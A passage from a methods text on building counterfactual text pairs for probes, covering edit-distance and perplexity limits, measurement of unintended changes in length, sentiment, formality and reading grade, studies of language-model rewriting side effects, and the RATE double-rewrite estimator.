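*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) reports a similar effect without any intended edit. The method converts biographies into embeddings, changes the embeddings and converts them back into text. Biographies reconstructed from unchanged embeddings had consistently lower perplexity than the originals. A probe could therefore use lower perplexity as another sign of editing if only one class of texts has passed through an editor.

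### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit discards every edit whose perplexity exceeds a fixed number. It is simple, but it can reject human writing and keep machine writing. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for counterfactual editors, reports an average GPT-2 perplexity of 41.3 for film reviews edited by Llama 2, 56.2 for those edited by human experts and 52.4 for those edited by crowd workers. A limit of 50 falls between the model's average and both human averages. For inference sentences, which are much shorter than the reviews, the crowd workers' average was 72.1, so the same limit would be far stricter.

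An absolute limit also rejects good edits of originals that were already hard to predict, such as reviews with unusual spelling. A relative limit compares each edit with its own original, which cancels much of the effect of topic and style. *TIGTEC* (2023) uses the ratio of the two perplexities. For Polyjuice, Wu and colleagues used the difference in log-probability under GPT-2. Some combinations of control codes and blanks had produced nonsense, so they dropped any output whose log-probability was more than 10 points below the original's, over either the whole sentence or just the changed part. In natural logarithms, a drop of 10 points makes a text about 22,000 times less probable.

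A log-probability filter depends on length differently from a perplexity filter. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each added token lowers it. Inserting five words with a probability of 0.1 each lowers the sum by 11.5, which is enough to exceed the limit even if the result is fluent. Deleting five words usually raises the sum. Perplexity averages over tokens, which tends to favor the longer version. Either filter can therefore change the average length difference between the two halves of the pairs, even if the editor's additions and deletions were balanced.

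Wu and colleagues suggest that fully automatic uses may benefit from a stricter limit than 10 points, but they warn that this reduces diversity because it can remove surprising but fluent changes. For example, a stricter limit might remove "It is great for no one", which is grammatical and clearly negative, because a language model may well assign it a much lower probability than "It is not great for kids". If a filter removes most of the unusual edits, the rest will rely on a few common substitutions.

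A limit on the drop in probability does not exclude edits that are more predictable than their originals. For probe data, it makes sense to limit the rise in probability too, and to check whether the average difference in log-perplexity between edits and originals is close to zero.

### When the limits conflict

Very small edits often fail to change the target property, especially in long texts. Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, tested this with a simple editor. It finds the word whose replacement most affects a classifier's prediction and substitutes an antonym, or a blank if there is none. On four sets of longer Amazon reviews (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products), replacing one word flipped less than 10% of the labels.

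Song and colleagues argue that longer texts need more changed words to reverse their meaning. In their main example, a film is described as "interesting" and "important", and replacing only "interesting" with "boring" leaves a sentence that both criticises and praises it. Their method searches for groups of up to three words that have the largest combined effect, and replacing such a group flipped more labels on every dataset. Trying three groups and counting a success if any of them worked added only a little more. These figures come from a classifier, not from people, and a better editor could sometimes do more with one word than an antonym dictionary can. Still, the result is in the expected direction, since a review with several complaints stays negative when only one of them is changed.

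CEval, a benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues presented at the 2024 International Natural Language Generation Conference, compares editors on the size and success of their edits and on the quality of the resulting text. It includes GBDA, which uses gradients to find changes that mislead a classifier. The results below are for 488 film reviews. A BERT classifier assigned the labels, and GPT-3.5 rated grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5. Distance is the raw count of changed tokens, averaged over edits that flipped the label.

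| Editor | Label flip rate | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70% | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| Human experts | 81% | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |

No method was best on all measures. MiCE and GBDA, which use the classifier during editing, flipped nearly every label but produced worse text than people did. Llama 2 produced the most fluent text by both measures, but it changed about three times as many tokens as the crowd workers and flipped fewer labels. A strict distance limit would remove most of Llama 2's edits, and a strict perplexity limit would remove many of MiCE's.

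People changed the fewest tokens, as in the CREST experiments, and here they also wrote better text than the specialised editors, so small edits don't have to make the text worse. Their edits flipped the classifier's prediction less often, but this is weak evidence that the edits failed, because Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the classifier was wrong in many of the cases where its prediction didn't flip.

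Perplexity and quality ratings can diverge widely. CREST had the second-lowest perplexity in the table, but its text received the worst quality rating. Llama 2 and CREST also had the two largest edit distances. The ratings themselves may be biased. GPT-3.5 and a second rater, Mistral-7B, both rated Llama 2's text higher than the human edits, and Nguyen and colleagues call for research into whether language models are biased as evaluators.

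An edit that is too small can leave traces of the original label in the text. In one short review, every editor replaced negative words such as "terrible" and "trash", but MiCE and CREST left "screwed up" unchanged, so the otherwise positive text still contained a complaint. Llama 2 and the human editors changed that phrase too. Nguyen and colleagues also found that only MiCE produced a noticeable number of texts near the classifier's decision boundary, with a probability of about 0.5 for the new label. This is consistent with MiCE's search, which stops as soon as the label flips. A tight distance limit can have the same effect on any editor's output, because it favours edits that barely change the target property.

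### What narrow edits leave unlearned

Small edits also tend to resemble one another. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines how this affects a classifier. In one example from an inference task, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every edit in the training set changes the verb, the number appears equally often under both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it.

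The same thing happens to a probe built from means. Suppose criticism expressed in adjectives moves the activations by (1, 0), and criticism expressed by describing unpleasant events moves them by (0, 1). If all the edits replace adjectives, the events are the same in both halves of each pair and the subtraction removes them. The mean difference is (1, 0), so the probe does not respond to a review that says the waiter spilled soup on a guest and left. If half the edits change adjectives and half change events, the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5), and the probe responds to both.

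Joshi and He analyzed a linear model in which several features reliably indicate the label. Under their assumptions, training on edits of only some of these features gives a larger error than training without edits if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal (measured by the squared distance of the class means from zero).

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on human-written edits for the inference task. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and the baseline used 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy on test edits of different types.

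| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions only | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Word replacements only | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Joshi and He found that training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type and lowered it on the others. Training on a broader type, the replacement of whole phrases, gave better accuracy on unfamiliar edits. When they kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on a separate inference dataset rose.

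On a question-answering task, however, training on word replacements raised accuracy on number changes from 61.0% to 70.8%, although most of that training set consisted of ordinary examples. Such training may also harm a probe less than a fine-tuned classifier. If a language model already represents different kinds of criticism along one direction, editing only adjectives could be enough to find that direction. Testing the probe on texts that express the property in other ways can show whether this holds.

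*NeuroCounterfactuals* provides further evidence against making edits as small as possible. Its looser, more fluent edits produced better classifiers than two automatic methods that made smaller changes, even with equal amounts of training data. But variants that differed more from the originals did worse.

### Choosing a threshold

The right limit on edit distance depends on how much text an editor must change to alter the target property. In the FIZLE experiments, good topic edits were about three times as large as sentiment edits, so a limit that suits sentiment would discard most of them.

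A researcher can set the distance limit by having people edit about 50 of the source texts, using the same definition of the target property as the automatic editor, and having other readers check which edits succeeded. If 95% of the successful edits have a distance below 0.25, a limit near 0.25 will remove wholesale rewrites and keep most edits of the size the property needs. Short and long texts should have separate limits, because 0.25 allows only one changed word in a five-word sentence but 50 in a 200-word review. The researcher can also use the sample to set fluency limits, by comparing the log-perplexity of each human edit with that of its original.

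Reading a sample of the edits that each limit removes can also help show whether the limit is useful. If the removed edits succeed as often as the kept ones, and their off-target changes are no larger or more consistent, the limit is only reducing the number and variety of pairs. If most of the removed edits express the property in an unusual way, the limit is too strict.

Even a well-chosen limit on edit distance is little help in detecting confounds, because distance has no direction. Adding 8 tokens and removing 8 tokens both give a distance of 8, so the measure can't distinguish changes that cancel out across pairs from changes that accumulate. If an editor reverses the sentiment of 200-word reviews and also adds an exclamation mark to each, the mark adds only about 0.005 to the normalized distance, yet it could be enough to tell the original from the edited version in every pair.

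In the original inference data, most hypotheses with a negation were contradictions, and Joshi and He found that edits people had written to be minimal made this association stronger. On test examples where a negation did not mean a contradiction, a model trained with the edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

A limit on edit distance limits how much the length can change, since the number of changed tokens can't be smaller than the difference in length. With a limit of 0.05, a 200-token review can gain or lose at most 10 tokens, which still allows the consistent 8-token gain from the earlier toy example.

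## Measuring unintended changes in topic, sentiment, length and style

Edit distance measures how much a text changed but not in which direction, so a researcher looking for confounds has to measure each off-target attribute separately and compare it between the two halves of each pair. The researcher first has to decide which changes count as unintended, since some follow from the edit itself.

### Entailed and avoidable changes

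Changes that an edit entails, such as a new pronoun after a change of gender, are part of the edit. All other changes are avoidable, even if they look natural. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) give clear examples in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. They used MEMIT, a method for overwriting single facts in a model's weights, to make GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Then they worked out what the altered model would have written in place of the original model's sentences.

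To make this comparison, they had to hold the model's randomness fixed. A language model gives every possible next token a score. One way to sample a token is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and choose the token with the highest total:

$$w_t=\arg\max_{w}\,\big[\ell_t(w)+u_t(w)\big]$$

Here $\ell_t(w)$ is the score of token $w$ at position $t$, and $u_t(w)$ is its random number. For each original sentence, Ravfogel and colleagues drew random numbers that would have produced it, then reused them with the altered model. Suppose the original model scores "Paris" at 5 and "Rome" at 2, and their random numbers are 0.5 and 1. The model picks "Paris" because its total is 5.5, compared with 3 for "Rome". If the altered model swaps the two scores, it picks "Rome", with a total of 6 compared with 2.5. Wherever the scores stay the same, the altered model picks the same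 word as the original.

They applied this to 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The altered model wrote Rome in 54.6% of them and still wrote Paris in the rest. It often changed other words too. In one sentence, besides changing Paris to Rome, it changed the Louvre's founder from a Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding year from 1308 to 1108.

A simple test of whether an additional change was necessary is to make only the requested change and see if the result contradicts itself. Changing only the Louvre's location to Rome gives "Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Rome in 1308", which is historically false but coherent, so the editor didn't need to change the founder and date. If the sentence had also called the Louvre the finest museum in France, the move to Rome would have required changing that description.

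Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such changes are either side effects of MEMIT or the result of the model's associations between places and other words. The second explanation would apply to any editor that is a language model, because "pope" becomes more likely once the text says "Rome". If this happened in many pairs, a probe for the museum's location could learn to detect mentions of popes. Texts unrelated to the Louvre also changed. The original model continued the openings of random Wikipedia sentences, and the altered model's versions of these continuations differed by an edit distance of about 10% to 15%. MEMIT was the most precise of the methods tested. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) later used Gumbel noise to generate versions of student writing that should receive a different score.

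Deciding before editing which changes belong to the target property settles many doubtful cases. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the instructions for changing a person's gender cover pronouns, gendered nouns, honorifics, first names and names inside email addresses. The editor must leave everything else alone, including awkward phrasing, so a corrected comma counts as an unintended change. The editor may also declare an edit infeasible.

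A list can't completely separate a property from the words that express it. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that a text can convey a patient's gender through pronouns or by stating it outright, and that a model may respond differently to each version. The researcher can at least record which version the pairs use.

### A measure for each attribute

Simple programs can measure most of the usual off-target attributes, but each measure has its own errors.

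| Attribute | Measure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens, using the tokenizer of the model under study | Almost none, though other tokenizers give different counts |
| Sentiment | A classifier's score | May treat slang or negation as negative |
| Topic | Share of pairs whose two texts get the same topic label | Misses changes within a topic |
| Formality | Heylighen–Dewaele score, based on parts of speech | Cannot tell a formal noun from a colloquial one |
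| Reading grade | Flesch–Kincaid formula | Depends on finding where sentences end |
| Typos | Words missing from a dictionary, per 100 words | Flags names, misses errors that are real words |

The formality score adds up the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and divides by two. The reading grade, meant to match US school grades, is

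$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

The earlier message to Sam shows that the formality score and the reading grade can respond differently to the same edit. In the careful formal version, "numbers" became "figures", "boss" became "director" and "wants" became "requires". Each new word has the same part of speech as the old one, so the formality score does not change and would not reveal the edit. But the new words add about three syllables to a 14-word text, which raises the reading grade by about 2.5.

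The reading grade can also change when the words stay the same. If a missing full stop makes two 10-word sentences look like one of 20 words, adding the full stop lowers the grade by 3.9. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) therefore made sure paragraphs in Reddit posts ended with full stops before scoring them. An editor that repairs punctuation only in the formal versions would appear to make them easier to read.

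Two changes can also cancel out in a single score. *CLEAR* (2025) finds that language models asked to improve arguments use longer words but shorter sentences. Shortening sentences by an average of five words lowers the reading grade by 1.95, and adding about 0.17 syllables per word raises it by the same amount. Together they leave the grade the same, although a probe could learn from either change. Recording words per sentence and syllables per word separately is safer.

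A text that judges several things may need a separate sentiment score for each. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) measures non-target consistency, the share of edits that leave the sentiment towards every other aspect unchanged. This measure is strict because an edit fails if even one other aspect changes. If a restaurant review has three other aspects and an editor preserves each one 95% of the time, independently, it preserves all three in only 86% of edits.

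Topic agreement doesn't show whether the topic changes mostly go in one direction. Suppose 20 out of 200 pairs change topic, so agreement is 90%. If ten of the versions with the target property moved from sport to business and ten from business to sport, the changes roughly cancel. If all 20 moved from sport to business, topic is a confound. The researcher should therefore also compare how often each topic occurs in the texts with the target property and in those without it.

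Random errors in a measure spread the differences out and make a confound look weaker than it is. Systematic errors can create a difference that isn't there. For example, a sentiment classifier that scores slang as slightly negative will rate formal versions as more positive even when they aren't. To detect this, the researcher can have people pick out pairs whose sentiment did not change, then check whether the classifier's scores for the two versions still differ on average.

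Asking a language model to compare the texts can't replace counting. Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare originals with their rewrites and checked its answers against their formulas. Its answers matched the formulas in 73.2% of cases on which text was harder to read, 73.3% on formality and 67.0% on vocabulary diversity. For length, where the program's word count is practically exact, agreement was still only 84.1%, but the question asked which version was more "verbose", which isn't quite the same as longer.

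### Signed and absolute differences

For an attribute $a$, the signed difference in pair $i$ is

$$d_i=a(x_i^{+})-a(x_i^{-})$$

where $x_i^{+}$ is the text with the target property and $x_i^{-}$ is the text without it, regardless of which one the editor wrote. The mean of these differences is the attribute's average change in the earlier formula for a probe built from means.

Suppose that in 200 pairs, the text with the property is on average 3 tokens longer than the text without it, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 tokens. The standardised shift is 3/10 = 0.3. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, a shift of this size means the text with the property is longer in about 62% of pairs. Someone who knew nothing about the property could identify the text that has it about 62% of the time by choosing the longer one, compared with 50% by guessing.

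The mean absolute difference ignores signs, so this shift barely changes it. It is about 8.3 tokens in this example and would be 8.0 if the average signed difference were zero. Absolute differences show how closely the pairs match, while signed differences show whether the mismatches tend in one direction. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction for model outputs: a flip rate measures how much the outputs change, while a regression that codes the two edit directions as +1 and −1 also measures which way they move. On short biographies, their method found a small but clear gender bias in predictions of people's occupations.

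Subtracting each original text's measurements from those of its edited version is also useful, because it can reveal rewriting artefacts that a comparison of texts with and without the property misses. Suppose half of the edits add the property, half remove it, and the editor always adds 3 tokens. The average length difference between texts with and without the property is zero, but edited texts are 3 tokens longer than their originals.

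The 62% figure applies to someone who can see both texts. A probe usually scores one text at a time, and lengths may vary far more across texts than within a pair. If the standard deviation across texts is 100 tokens, the best guess from a single text's length is right only 50.6% of the time.

The 3 tokens can still distort a probe built from means. In the earlier toy example, they tilt the probe's direction by 8.5 degrees, so adding 133 tokens to a new text raises its score as much as adding the property does. Lengths vary by about 100 tokens, so differences that large will be common.

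### Testing whether a difference is small enough

Researchers often use a paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error. In the length example, the standard error is 10/√200 = 0.71 tokens, so the ratio is 4.2, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 20 pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the ratio would be 1.3, which is not significant. But a non-significant result from a small sample doesn't show that an attribute is balanced. In this case, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.7 to 7.7 tokens, so the data would be compatible with a large shift.

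An equivalence test checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The researcher first chooses a margin, for example 2 tokens, then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the mean difference is above −2 and one for whether it is below 2. Both must succeed to show equivalence. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely between −2 and 2.

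| Pairs | Mean difference | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalent within 2 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | −0.9 to 6.9 | not significant | not shown |
| 200 | 3 | 1.8 to 4.2 | significant | not shown |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | significant | yes |

All three rows assume a standard deviation of 10 tokens. In the last row, the ordinary test detects a real difference that is too small to matter by the chosen standard. The number of pairs limits what an equivalence test can establish. If the true difference is zero, about 214 pairs give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 2 tokens.

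The margin should depend on how much the attribute could affect the probe. In the toy example, an average difference of 2 tokens tilts the direction by 5.7 degrees, which may be acceptable. But a model might respond more strongly to one missing greeting than to 20 extra tokens, so using the same standardised margin for every attribute would be hard to justify.

Limits on individual pairs don't replace this test because, like a limit on edit distance, they allow small, consistent changes. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* requires each rewrite to have between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original number of words, so a 200-word text can lose up to 50 words or gain up to 60. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), which studies the effect of polite prompts, limits the token difference within each pair and also controls for length when estimating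 the effect.

Counts of typos or exclamation marks are often zero, with a few large values, so the normal approximation may be poor. A paired bootstrap avoids this approximation. It draws whole pairs at random with replacement and recomputes the mean difference, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 90% of these mean differences gives the interval for the equivalence test.

### Guessing the property from off-target measures

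Several small differences can add up to a strong cue. To check for this, a researcher can train a classifier to predict which text in each pair has the target property, using only the differences in length, sentiment, reading grade and so on.

Each training example is the difference between the measures of the two texts in a pair, subtracted in random order. The classifier predicts whether the first or second text has the property, and is tested on unseen pairs. If the measures contain no usable information, it will be right about half the time.

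In the example, a classifier using only length would be about 62% accurate. If it used four uncorrelated measures, each with a standardised shift of 0.3, their best combination would have a shift of 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, giving an accuracy of 73%. Combining strongly correlated measures adds much less. Leaving out one measure at a time shows which ones the classifier depends on.

With 200 test pairs, guessing usually gives an accuracy between 43% and 57%, so 55% would be weak evidence of a confound. The researcher can also train a version of the classifier on the measures of single texts, which is closer to how a probe works. Both texts from a pair must then be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a flexible classifier may match a test text to its near-identical partner in the training set, copy the partner's label, which is always the opposite one, and score below 50%.

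An accuracy near 50% is evidence only about the measured attributes. For example, if exclamation marks are a confound and nobody counts them, this classifier can score 50% even when a probe separates the pairs perfectly. Noisy measures can also hide a confound. If random error doubles the variance of the measured differences, a standardised shift of 0.3 falls to 0.21, and the accuracy falls from 62% to 58%. A language model's activations may represent the same attribute much more precisely than the researcher's measure does.

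Changes entailed by the intended edit can raise the classifier's accuracy even when the editor has made no mistake. For example, replacing pronouns to change a person's gender may slightly alter the token count, and the classifier will use that difference too. High accuracy therefore needs an explanation before anyone attributes it to an editing error.

### How much language models change besides what was asked

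Chang and colleagues tested for side effects in rewriting by placing every text in a four-dimensional "goal space", with axes for reading grade, formality, length and vocabulary diversity. They measured vocabulary diversity as the average number of words in a stretch of text before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below a threshold, usually 0.72. This measure is considered valid only for texts of at least 50 words, so they excluded shorter ones.

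On each axis, 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of 8,303 texts from news, Reddit, novels and screen synopses. This range runs from grade 2.8 to 12.9 on the reading axis and from 78 to 1,509 words on the length axis.

A rewriting request starts at the source text's position $z_0$ and has a target position $z^*$. The rewrite ends up at $\hat z$. Chang and colleagues split the error $z^*-\hat z$ into two parts, one along the requested direction $r=z^*-z_0$ and one at right angles to it:

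$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert(z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel r}\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\lVert(z^*-\hat z)_{\perp r}\rVert}{\lVert\hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures how far the rewrite fell short of the requested change or overshot it. Orthogonality measures how much of the total change was perpendicular to the requested change. A perfect rewrite scores 0 on both.

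For example, suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but equally formal. Written as (reading grade, formality), the source scores are (0.3, 0.4) and the target scores are (0.7, 0.4), an increase of about four school grades. The rewrite scores (0.6, 0.7). Its reading grade is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Its formality also rose by 0.3, and the total movement was 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

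The main test set had 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. Each request was to change three of the four attributes and leave the fourth unchanged. The best median orthogonality from a single attempt was 0.718, by Llama-3.3-70B. At that value, a rewrite moves about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects were hardly smaller. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

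This result probably overstates the problem for counterfactual edits that target one property. When a request covers three attributes, changing them in the wrong proportions counts as sideways movement even if the fourth attribute stays fixed. For instance, if a user asks for reading grade and formality to increase by 0.4 each, but they increase by 0.4 and 0.1, orthogonality is 0.51, although the user asked for both to increase.

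Edits to reading difficulty do show a consistent off-target change in formality. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make texts harder to read, without mentioning formality, the texts also tended to become more formal. The model did worse when a request went against this association, with a median distance from the target of 0.535 when reading difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when they had to move in the same direction. An editor that makes this off-target change would confound formality with reading difficulty in a probe's training pairs.

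#### Attempts to reduce the side effects

More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, Chang and colleagues tried specific suggestions, step-by-step plans and an instruction to change nothing else even if the text became awkward. Some prompts brought the requested changes closer to the right size, but orthogonality stayed high.

Best-of-N sampling, which generates several rewrites and keeps the one closest to the target, worked better. With four attempts per text, the small Llama model had a median orthogonality of 0.673, better than any larger model's single attempt. But each doubling of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median distance from the target by at most 0.031. The selection used the same four measures as the evaluation, so it could not favour rewrites that preserved anything else, such as tone.

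Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for output close to the target. This experiment covered only reading grade and formality, and each request was to change just one of them, so any change in the other was off-target. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests involving texts the model had not seen in training.

| Model | Distance from target | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
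|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to avoid sideways movement only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full distance | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full distance made the model much better at producing the requested change but did not reduce average side effects. The model trained only to avoid sideways movement almost eliminated side effects but was worse at producing the requested change.

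The untrained model's orthogonality is low partly because it copied the source text unchanged in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%), and a copy has no side effects. If these copies count as zero, the average for the rest is about 0.169, slightly above the 0.160 of the trained model, which never copied. Off-target measures should therefore exclude failed edits, because an editor can otherwise score well by leaving the text unchanged.

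After training, side effects no longer depended much on whether a request moved reading difficulty and formality in the same direction or in opposite directions. The gap in average orthogonality between the two kinds of request fell from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because same-direction requests got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322. Opposite-direction requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

One rewrite shows how the remaining side effects arise. When asked to make a news text less formal, the trained model replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and added many filler words. The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6 even though the words became shorter. Most readers would probably find the slangy version no harder, so part of the increase in reading grade may be an artifact of the formula. However, a probe could still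 learn the difference in sentence length.

### Newer models and attributes nobody listed

The Chang study tested models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two small OpenAI reasoning models, and Llama 3, Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three somewhat newer but smaller, cheaper models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Neither study therefore shows how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

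Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Each student had received expert feedback on a first draft and written a second one. The researchers gave language models the same first drafts and feedback, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only. They then compared sentence embeddings of the first and second drafts.

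The students' revisions moved the embeddings slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction as one another, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed a writer's view that America is "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars into a firm statement that it isn't, and added a condition under which it would be.

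The models had also received feedback on content, which may have encouraged larger changes than a plain editing prompt would, and all the essays had the same subject. Still, using more pairs will not average out changes that share a direction.

Embeddings can reveal such a shift without a list of attributes. Let $v_i$ be the edited text's embedding minus the original's. The ratio

$$R=\frac{\big\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\big\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

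is 1 if all the changes point the same way and near 0 if they cancel. With 200 changes of equal size in random directions, it would be about 0.07. But if every edit adds the target property, the property itself will produce a high ratio. The check works better when half of the edits add the property and half remove it, since the intended changes then largely cancel and what remains is mostly due to rewriting. Like embedding similarity, it can still miss typos and punctuation.

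The models also used roughly twice as much emotional language, both positive and negative. A single sentiment score could miss this because the two increases offset each other. *CLEAR*, by contrast, finds that rewriting made arguments more negative overall, and that models shortened texts by about 5% to 37% on average. The direction of a side effect evidently depends on the model, the instruction and the texts, so a researcher can't apply a correction from one study to another editor.

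### Changes of meaning that readers disagree about

Some off-target changes affect facts rather than style, and no simple program can count them. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (October 2026), Wu, Ho and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, to rewrite claims from scientific papers, then had people look for factual changes. Some prompts asked for a more cautious tone or for text that would impress reviewers, and told the model not to alter the facts. Others told it to insert exactly one word, either a hedge such as "approximately" or an ornament such as "notably".

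Four of the study's co-authors compared rewrites with the originals without knowing which instruction had produced each rewrite. A rewrite failed if any possible evidence could support one version but not the other, so changing "20% better" to "approximately 20% better" counted as a change of meaning. In 81.8% of their 391 judgments, which covered 282 claims, they found the meaning unchanged. The rate was 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers, 78.1% for those in a cautious tone, 84.5% for those with an inserted hedge and 90.0% for those with an inserted ornament.

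The rate for cautious rewrites is probably too favourable. Before choosing the sample, Wu, Ho and colleagues removed the 26.3% of cautious rewrites in which a program had found a new hedge just before a number, unit or comparison. If all of those had changed the meaning, the rate for the full set would be about 58%.

The raters often disagreed on individual claims. On the 109 claims that two people judged, they agreed 78.9% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. Kappa is

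$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Since 83% of these judgments were "preserved", two people answering at random in that proportion would agree in 0.83² + 0.17² = 71.8% of cases. The observed 78.9% is only slightly higher.

Wu, Ho and colleagues attribute the low kappa mainly to this imbalance. They also report Gwet's AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance agreement, here 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 28.2%, and gives a corrected agreement of 0.71. This is a reasonable defence of the overall rate, but it doesn't make the labels for single claims reliable. One rater found a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. They judged partly different claims, but a gap that large suggests they also applied different standards. A researcher with only one rater could therefore report anything from 67% to 95%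 of edits as faithful.

The study also shows that models can respond to small wording changes even when their answers stay the same. Eleven vision-language models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, judged whether a table or figure supported each claim. Accuracy changed little in most cases. But when the evidence contradicted the claim, the cautious rewrites raised the estimated probability of "supported" by 0.024 to 0.090 in all eleven models. Inserting a single hedge also raised it in every model, by 0.014 to 0.037.

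Some of this is sensible, because a hedged claim is easier to support. In a check with one of the models, the shifts remained after Wu, Ho and colleagues removed the rewrites with hedges before numbers or comparisons. They did not examine activations, but a wording change that consistently changes a model's output probably changes its activations too. Wu, Ho and colleagues list 39 hedges, from "allegedly" to "usually", and a researcher could easily add a count of them to the off-target measures.

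## Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Researchers can count off-target attributes, such as hedges, only if they think of them first. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction that doesn't need a list of these attributes. The editor changes the target property and then changes it back, and the researcher compares the two rewritten texts with each other instead of with the original. If the editor corrects typos whatever it is asked to do, both texts have correct spelling, so spelling no longer contributes to the difference between them.

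RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Its purpose is to measure how much an attribute of a text, such as sentiment or length, affects the score a reward model gives it. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y(1))-R(x,y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are two versions of an answer that are identical except that the first has the property and the second lacks it. A dataset contains only one version of each answer. The naive estimate compares the average score of the answers that have the property with the average score of those that don't, so it includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups.

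### The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimators

Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be the text an editor returns when asked to give $y$ the value $w$. For an original that has the property, the two estimators are

$$\tilde\delta=R(y)-R(\text{Re}(y,0)),\qquad \delta=R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1))-R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

and for an original that lacks it,

$$\tilde\delta=R(\text{Re}(y,1))-R(y),\qquad \delta=R(\text{Re}(y,1))-R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$$

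The single-rewrite estimator $\tilde\delta$ compares the original with its rewrite. The double-rewrite estimator $\delta$ compares the rewrite with its own rewrite, called the double rewrite. RATE averages $\delta$ separately over the originals with the property and those without it, then combines the averages in proportion to the size of each group. The separate averages can be informative because making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it.

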